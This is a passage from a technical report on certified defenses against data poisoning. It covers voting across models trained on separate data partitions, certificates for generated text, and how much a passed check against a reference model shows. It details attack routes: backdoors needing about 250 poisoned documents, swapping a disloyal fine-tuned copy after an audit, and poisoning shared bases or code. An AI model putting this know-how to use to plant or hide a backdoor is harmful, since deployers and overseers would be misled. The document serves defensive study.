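| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so large certificates require many models. But each additional model leaves less data for the others. Digits are easy enough to classify that a model trained on about 20 images is right half the time, and the combined vote of 3,000 such models is 93% accurate. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 made the certificates smaller, because the models were so inaccurate that few votes had a clear winner.

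Even with 50 models, the vote was right on only 70% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the ordinary networks in the churn experiments reached 94%. That is a large loss of accuracy for tolerating nine changes among 50,000 training images. However, the certificates are conservative because they allow for an attacker who chooses the most damaging changes separately for each test image, so ten poisoned images would not necessarily change the answers on the other half of the test set.

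Levine and Feizi recovered most of the lost accuracy by first training one network to learn general visual features from all the CIFAR-10 images without their labels. Each of 1,000 small classifiers then used those features and learned from the labels in its own part of the data. The classifiers' vote was 89.02% accurate, and for half of the test images it could withstand 392 changed labels. The guarantee covers only changed labels, because an attacker who could alter the images might corrupt the shared features and affect all 1,000 classifiers.

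### Overlapping parts

An attacker gains nothing by poisoning a model that already votes for the attacker's answer. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses this fact to get larger certificates from the same data. The method splits the data into kd pieces, where d is a whole number the developer chooses, and trains kd models on d pieces each. Each model is still trained on 1/k of the data on average, but each example is now used to train d models.

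Consider the d models that learned from piece j. Suppose W of them vote for the winner and R for the rival. Changing one example in that piece can at worst turn all d votes to the rival, which narrows the lead by

d + W − R

The largest possible value is 2d, when all d models support the winner. The attacker then does as much damage, relative to the number of models, as in the original method. If d = 4 and the four models split evenly, the lead shrinks by 4 instead of 8. The developer knows that an answer survives m changes if the m largest of these values add up to less than the lead.

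The improvement is modest because the attacker can choose the most damaging pieces. At the same accuracy, the method increased the share of test images with a certified answer by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, but the developer has to train and run d times as many models.

Other researchers train each model on a random sample of the data instead. Their certificates have a small probability of being wrong, and have also been weaker. For attacks that make 10 changes to the CIFAR-10 training data, Wang and colleagues report that Levine and Feizi's method certified correct answers on more than 46% of test images, while random sampling certified less than 40%.

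### A larger dataset

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, repeated the original method on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. To save computing power, they shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, which makes them harder to classify.

| Models | Accuracy of the vote | Largest possible certificate |
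|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 0 |
| 3 | 35.92% | 1 |
| 4 | 32.06% | 2 |
| 7 | 25.96% | 3 |
| 9 | 23.57% | 4 |
| 16 | 18.29% | 8 |

Tolerating a single poisoned image therefore reduced accuracy by almost a third. The loss was smaller on an easier task, in which the system only had to include the right class among its 100 best guesses. Sixteen models did this for 83.17% of images, and a single model for 97.03%.

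Training many models did not take more computing power. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower, dividing its width by √k, because the computation a network needs grows roughly with the square of its width. Training the 16 small networks took 2.9 hours altogether, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. Processing the 50,000 test images was slower, taking 78 seconds instead of 14.

Voting could not make up for poor models. A network trained on a sixteenth of the data was right on 10.93% of images, and the vote raised this only to 18.29%. Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of models by first training one model on a small share of the data, because if that model isn't good enough on its own, the vote probably won't be either.

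A theoretical limit may lie behind these results. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, summarize what other researchers call the Lethal Dose Conjecture. It holds that the number of poisoned examples a system can tolerate on a particular input is roughly proportional to

N / n

where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs to get that input right. Splitting the data into N/n parts of n examples each would come close to this limit. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and n is usually unknown.

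The same ratio suggests that a vote among language models could protect facts that appear on thousands of web pages much better than facts that appear on only a few dozen. If a fact appears on only 40 pages, at most 40 of 1,000 models can learn it from those pages, and the others have to guess. The vote could then be wrong even without an attack, and a few dozen poisoned pages might be enough to change it.

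### Certificates for generated text

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models, because they write one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose 500 models vote on every token, and an attacker changes the first. All the models then continue from a different beginning, so the votes they would have cast on the original answer no longer apply. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) give the whole answer the smallest certificate of any of its tokens. An attacker with fewer changes than that cannot alter the first token. The models therefore start the second token from the same text, so the attacker cannot alter that one either, and so on to the end.

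Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish two guarantees. Stability means no token of the answer changes, which is often stricter than necessary. For example, it is harmless if an answer about cleaning a kitchen begins with "To" instead of "You". Validity means the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful answer, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

An attacker usually needs more changes to force a particular answer than to alter the current one. In the road-sign example, the attacker can make "speed limit" win with 31 changes. If the attacker instead wants a label that has only 10 votes, they can first move 60 votes to it from "stop", which leaves "stop" and "speed limit" with 90 each and the target with 70. Moving 7 more votes from each of the two leaders leaves them with 83 each and the target with 84. This takes 74 changes in total, and Ghitu and Wicker prove that fewer would not be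 enough if each change can flip only one vote.

They tested validity on an AI agent that must choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each copy on 100 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different tool. With 500 models, this guaranteed minimum cannot exceed about 250, so the models agreed almost unanimously on at least half of the requests.

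The agent chose the right tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times as fast, because the models could share the earlier layers, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163. An operator could also save time by running the models in parallel on many GPUs.

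Free text was much harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of human preferences among 20 copies of each of three small language models. With the basic method, one change to the data could not alter about the first six tokens of an average answer. Against nine changes, the method protected half a token or less. Blocking one specific harmful answer worked better, protecting an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one change and about 8 or 9 against nine.

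Both experiments partitioned only the data for the last stage of training. The 500 agents all started from one pretrained model, and none of these certificates covers its pretraining data.

### Setting the certificate beside 250 documents

The attack by Souly and colleagues is a useful test of what a certificate would have to achieve, because it needed 250 poisoned documents at every model size. Those documents contained only about 420,000 tokens, while the largest model trained on 260 billion.

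Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples in total or 100,000. More clean data can still help partitioned training, because it lets a developer train more models of the same quality.

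Suppose a developer splits the pretraining data at random among k models, and the attacker has published 250 poisoned documents. The expected number of models that receive at least one of them is k(1 − (1 − 1/k)²⁵⁰).

| Models | Models that the poison reaches, on average | Poisoned documents per model, on average | Which answers the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 2.5 | None |
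| 1,000 | 221 | 0.25 | Those with a lead of more than 500 votes |

With 100 models, even a unanimous vote tolerates only 50 changed votes, so no answer can be certified against 250 documents. With 1,000 models, 250 documents can affect at most 250 of them and narrow a lead by at most 500 votes. If all the other models choose the same alternative, the winning answer needs at least 751 votes to be certified.

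Splitting the training data among 1,000 models would make each one very small. Souly and colleagues gave each model about 20 training tokens per weight. At that ratio, the 260 billion tokens that trained one model with 13 billion weights would be enough for 1,000 models with 13 million weights each, or 100 models with 130 million. Few developers would give up that much capability, so this kind of certificate is more realistic for fine-tuning, where each model can start from the same pretrained base. In the tool-choosing test, the median certificate of 249 was well above the 50 to 90 examples that backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the tasks were different.

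The certificate probably understates the protection that 100 models would give. It assumes that a single poisoned document can control a model's vote, but Souly and colleagues found that even 100 poisoned documents were too few. If 250 poisoned documents are split at random among 100 models, most models receive between one and four and the worst affected is likely to receive about seven, so the backdoor would very probably fail in all of them. This is an extrapolation, because the smallest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 600 million weights, and a different attack might need fewer documents.

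Wang and Feizi measured this extra protection on ImageNet. They placed a black square in the middle of some training pictures and gave them the attacker's label. With 16 models, no certificate can exceed 8 poisoned pictures, but in some cases the vote resisted much larger attacks.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Backdoor's success against one model | Against a vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
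| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.49% | 99.00% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 2.13% |

A network needs many examples to learn the single pixel, and splitting the data leaves each model with too few. The large square is easy to learn, and about 80 poisoned images per model were plenty. By the same reasoning, an attacker who knew that a developer had split the pretraining data 100 ways could compensate by publishing more poisoned documents. Giving a typical model between 100 and 250 of them would take between 10,000 and 25,000 in total.

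The attacker would need fewer documents if they could all go to just over half of the models. Levine and Feizi's hash is the sum of the pixel values, which an attacker could adjust by changing a few pixels. Wang and Feizi multiply each value by a secret random weight before adding them and taking a remainder. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't steer examples toward chosen models. The theorem doesn't depend on this secrecy, because it already allows for every change affecting a different model.

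A vote among models trained on separate parts of a dataset could also serve as the reference for a suspect model trained on all of it. Unlike a second model trained on the whole dataset, these models would probably not acquire the suspect's backdoor, so a checker would not need other data. But they would be much weaker than the suspect and would disagree with it on many ordinary questions, so a narrow backdoor would be hard to pick out before someone uses it.

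### Routes that the theorem leaves open

The proof needs every model to depend only on its own part of the data, and the attacker to change only a limited number of examples. Several routes from earlier sections break one of these conditions:

- Shared pretrained parts. If the supplier of OLMo 2 1B had planted a backdoor in it, all 500 tool-choosing agents could have inherited the backdoor, and their near-unanimous votes would have produced large certificates for the attacker's answers.
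- Anything that the developer computes from the whole dataset. Levine and Feizi found that existing code for one of their networks adjusted the brightness of images using averages over the full training set, even when it trained on a small subset. They corrected this, because one poisoned image could otherwise have influenced every model. For a language model, the developer would also have to look at the tokenizer and at any filter or deduplication program whose decision about one document depends on the others.
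- Shared code. The models in a partitioned vote normally share all their code, including any corrupted library, unlike references from different companies.
- Attackers who can change a large number of examples. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. An insider could add tens of thousands of fine-tuning conversations, as Lamerton and Roger did to install their secret loyalty. Wang and Feizi describe a variant, Temporal Aggregation, that splits the data by date instead of by hash. Its guarantee limits how long the attacker has been active, so an attacker who started recently reaches only the models trained on recent data, however many examples they publish.
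- Staff who edit the finished weights. An employee who can alter 126 of 250 models controls the vote, and one who can alter the program that counts the votes needs to change nothing else. A checker with access to the data can catch edited weights by retraining some of the models and comparing them bit for bit. Training is already deterministic, and repeating one model costs only about 1/250 of the whole run. The checker would have to repeat enough of the models to be likely to include an altered one.

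## Judging how much a passed check shows

None of the checks rules out every way of planting behavior, so a sabotaged model can pass. A pass is more reassuring when the reference is unlikely to have the same planted behavior and the comparison was likely to expose planted behavior that the reference lacks.

Suppose an agency that awards road-building contracts buys a language model to summarize and compare bids. The supplier pretrained and fine-tuned the model itself, and hands over the weights and a list of data sources, but not the data. The agency worries that someone has made the model favor one construction firm, and it has the resources for one comparison with an independent reference and perhaps one further check.

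### Which checks cover which routes

In the table, comparing answers also requires a question that triggers the planted behavior, and comparing internals requires an input at least related to that behavior. Voting and data partitions block a planted answer during use, even if no one notices the plant. A "broad" plant is one that affects many ordinary answers.

| Where the plant entered | Exact repeat | Comparison of answers | Comparison of internals | Voting | Data partitions |
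|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | No, the repeat learns the same poison | If the reference learned from other text | Only a broad plant, and only if the reference learned from other text | If most members learned from other text | Up to the certified number of documents |
| Fine-tuning data | Only if the trainer left the examples out of the declared data | If the reference learned from other examples | If the checker has a clean base | If most members learned from other examples | Up to the certified number of examples |
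| Teacher or grader model | No, the repeat uses the same outputs | If the reference had other teachers and graders | If the reference had other teachers and graders | If most members had other teachers and graders | No, if one teacher served every part |
| Training code | If the checker runs separately written code | If the reference came from other code | If the reference came from other code | If most members came from other code | No, the models share their code |
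| Random numbers | Only if the numbers had to come from a public source | Not the known attacks | Not the known attacks | If most members used other generators | No, if the models share a generator |
| Pretrained base | Only if the repeat covers the base's own training | If the reference has another base | Only a broad plant, and only if the reference has another base | If most members have other bases | No, if the models share the base |
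| Finished weights | If the repeat covers every step | Not a cryptographic backdoor | If the checker has the original weights | If most members are intact | If most models are intact |
| File swapped after the check | No | No | No | If most members are intact | If most models are intact |

The agency cannot repeat the training without the data, and the supplier trained one model, not hundreds on separate parts of the data. That leaves the two comparisons and voting. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a simple form of voting for governments, in which they buy models from several developers and employees use one model to check another's work.

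### From a pass to a probability

Let s be the chance that the reference has the same plant as the suspect, if the suspect has one. Let d be the chance that the comparison reveals a plant that the reference lacks. A sabotaged model fails only if the reference lacks the plant and the comparison then reveals it, which has probability (1 − s)d. If there are no false alarms, a clean model always passes. Bayes' rule then gives

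odds of a plant after a pass = odds before × (1 − (1 − s)d)

The agency can estimate s by considering the routes one at a time. Suppose it thinks that a plant, if there is one, has a 40% chance of having come from public web text, a 20% chance from a teacher model, and a 40% chance from someone inside the supplier. It judges that the reference would have picked up the plant half the time in the first two cases and never in the last. Then s = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

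If the agency initially estimated a 10% chance of a plant, the odds were 1 to 9, or 0.111. With d = 0.5, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.65, giving 0.072, or a probability of 6.7%. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often suppliers' models contain planted behavior.

| s | d | Factor | Chance of a plant after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 6.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 9.8% |
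| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.986 | 9.9% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.2% |

If s is close to 1, a passed check shows little, because the reference would usually give the same planted answer. If d is close to 0, it shows little even when the reference is perfectly clean. In practice, d may be close to 0 for a narrow loyalty, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors got no loyal answers with their fixed questions until they knew the politician's name. Even a comparison that never misses a difference leaves the agency at 3.2%, because it cannot reveal a plant that both models have.

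A single value of d also doesn't show which plants the check tends to miss. Suppose half of the possible plants are broad, with d = 0.9, and half are narrow, with d = 0.1. The average is still 0.5 and the result is still 6.7%, but narrow plants now account for about 72% of the remaining risk. Repeating the same kind of comparison would do little to detect them.

### What a second reference adds

The agency could spend the rest of its budget on another reference. The gain depends on whether the agency asks new questions and whether the new reference has the same ancestry as the old one, in which case either both have the plant or neither does. The table keeps s = 0.3 and d = 0.5 for each comparison and assumes that new questions have an independent chance of exposing the plant.

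| Second reference | Questions | Factor for both passes | Chance of a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ancestry | Same | 0.65 | 6.7% |
| Same ancestry | New | 0.475 | 5.0% |
| Separate ancestry | Same | 0.545 | 5.7% |
| Separate ancestry | New | 0.4225 | 4.5% |

A second reference with the same ancestry adds nothing if the agency asks it the same questions. New questions help, but the agency could ask them of the first reference and avoid paying for a second. The factor never falls below s, however many references of this ancestry pass. When s is 0.95, a second reference with new questions lowers the chance of a plant only from 9.8% to 9.7%.

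Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work through the same problem for safety arguments. In their example, an argument that safety software rarely fails has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and leaves 10% doubt even if the assumption is true, so it gives 81% confidence. Adding a second argument of the same quality raises confidence to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both assumptions are false, and to 85.5% if there is a 5% chance. If each assumption is false whenever the other is, confidence stays at 81%.

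Combining two different kinds of argument gave more confidence. A statistical test that gave 81% confidence alone and a mathematical proof that gave 90% alone gave 98.1% together, assuming that their assumptions were independent. The agency has no proof to use, but it could look for a check that would fail for different reasons, such as asking to have an auditor read the fine-tuning data at the supplier's offices. That check depends on the auditor recognizing poisoned data and doesn't require a clean reference.

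Additional supporting evidence can lower confidence. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) found a plausible case in which a second argument cut doubt to a third of its earlier level, and others in which a fully successful second argument increased doubt. They do not claim to know whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

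In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) model a police line-up in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of line-ups, however, the procedure is faulty, and each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the chance of guilt to 95%. Beyond a certain number, each further witness who agrees lowers it, because unanimity among so many is more likely in a faulty line-up.

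The agency should likewise raise its estimate of s if several references agree with the suspect more closely than separately trained models normally do.

### How false alarms change the result

Clean models also disagree, so a check may fail a model that has no plant. Let f be the chance that an innocent difference causes a failure, and suppose it is the same for clean and sabotaged models. A clean model then passes with probability 1 − f, and a sabotaged one with probability (1 − f)(1 − (1 − s)d). The 1 − f cancels, so a pass means exactly what it did before. A failure means much less, because it multiplies the odds by

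(1 − (1 − f)(1 − (1 − s)d)) / f

With s = 0.3 and d = 0.5, a failed check raises the chance of a plant from 10% to 46% if f is 5%, but only to 17% if f is 30%. If there were no false alarms (f = 0), a failed check would prove that a plant was present.

In practice, false alarms also weaken a pass, because reviewers may dismiss real signs of a plant along with them. Two language models differ on so many questions that a reviewer must dismiss most of the differences before the suspect can pass. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a share m of the differences that a plant caused, d falls to d(1 − m). With m = 0.4, d drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and the chance of a plant after a pass rises from 6.7% to 8.1%.

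### How the developer's records limit the checks

The values of s and d depend partly on what the developer recorded during training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, describes three levels of protection, and developers audit the finished model at all three.

| Level | What the developer does besides auditing | What a checker can do |
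|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Logs all training data so that nobody can tamper with the record, and prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model | Screen the data and measure its overlap with the reference's data. Repeat the run, if the developer also recorded the code, random numbers and arithmetic |
| Plan B | Only prevents swapping | Compare answers and internals, with a rough guess at s |
| Plan C | Neither | Make the same comparisons, but only for the copy it received |

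The note's writer suspects that the leading AI companies are at Plan C today, but gives no evidence about any particular company. At that level an attacker does not need to poison any data. The easiest attack is probably to fine-tune a disloyal copy and substitute it for the model that passed the audit.

The agency in the example can protect itself against this because it has the weights. It can record a checksum of the file it tested and confirm that it is still running the same file. If it used the supplier's online service instead, it would have to rely on the supplier to keep serving the same model. A 3% chance of a later swap to a sabotaged model would raise the overall chance of a plant from 6.7% to 9.5%, removing most of the benefit of the check.

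Plan B works better if the checker acts after the attacker and keeps its methods secret. Forethought suggests testing both advantages in experiments and giving the defenders more computing power than the attackers. The writer thinks Plan B will ultimately be insufficient and that developers should use it only while they build Plan A. The note also says that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but Lamerton and Roger's results, published four months later, suggest this is too optimistic for narrow loyalties.

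Under Plan A, a full record of every training step would include the weights, gradients, random seeds and data, which Banerjee and Aarne expect to create major storage problems. The logged data would also still need screening. They calculate that even if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could backdoor a model trained on 100 trillion tokens by publishing 287 million poisoned tokens, less than 0.0003% of the total. They extrapolate this from the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to backdoor far smaller models. If a checker later discovered planted behavior, they could still search the log for its source.

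### Questions for a reviewer

A supplier may tell the agency that its model must be sound because it agrees with models from other companies. A reviewer should ask:

- Against which route is the diversity supposed to protect? Models with different architectures may still have learned from one poisoned dataset, as Draganov and colleagues showed, and models with different data may have used the same corrupted library.
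- What do the models have in common, and who confirmed it? The answer should cover teachers, graders and staff as well as datasets.
- Do the models read the same sources when they answer? *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that separately built models can all go wrong because they rely on one corrupted search index or tool.
- How often did the check find behavior that someone had planted as a test? Banerjee and Aarne recommend slipping known malicious samples past data filters to see whether the filters still work. The agency could do the same with its comparison by fine-tuning a few copies of the model to favor an invented firm.
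- How many models have ever supported the same wrong answer? *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues for measuring this concentration of votes instead of counting vendors.
- Who made the tools that compared the models? *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that attackers can compromise safety monitors too. If an AI judge sorted the differences, the supplier of that judge needs the same scrutiny as the supplier of the reference.
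- Which alarms did the checker dismiss, and why?
- Could the attacker have known in advance which reference and questions the checker would use?
- Is the model in use the one that passed? The supplier should be able to produce matching checksums, and the reviewer should also ask who can change the model's standing instructions, because a new system prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger.
- Who tried to prove the argument wrong? *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests giving that job to a separate team, which may notice problems that the original team missed. The team has to engage with the argument that the supplier actually made, because a completely independent one might raise objections that don't apply.
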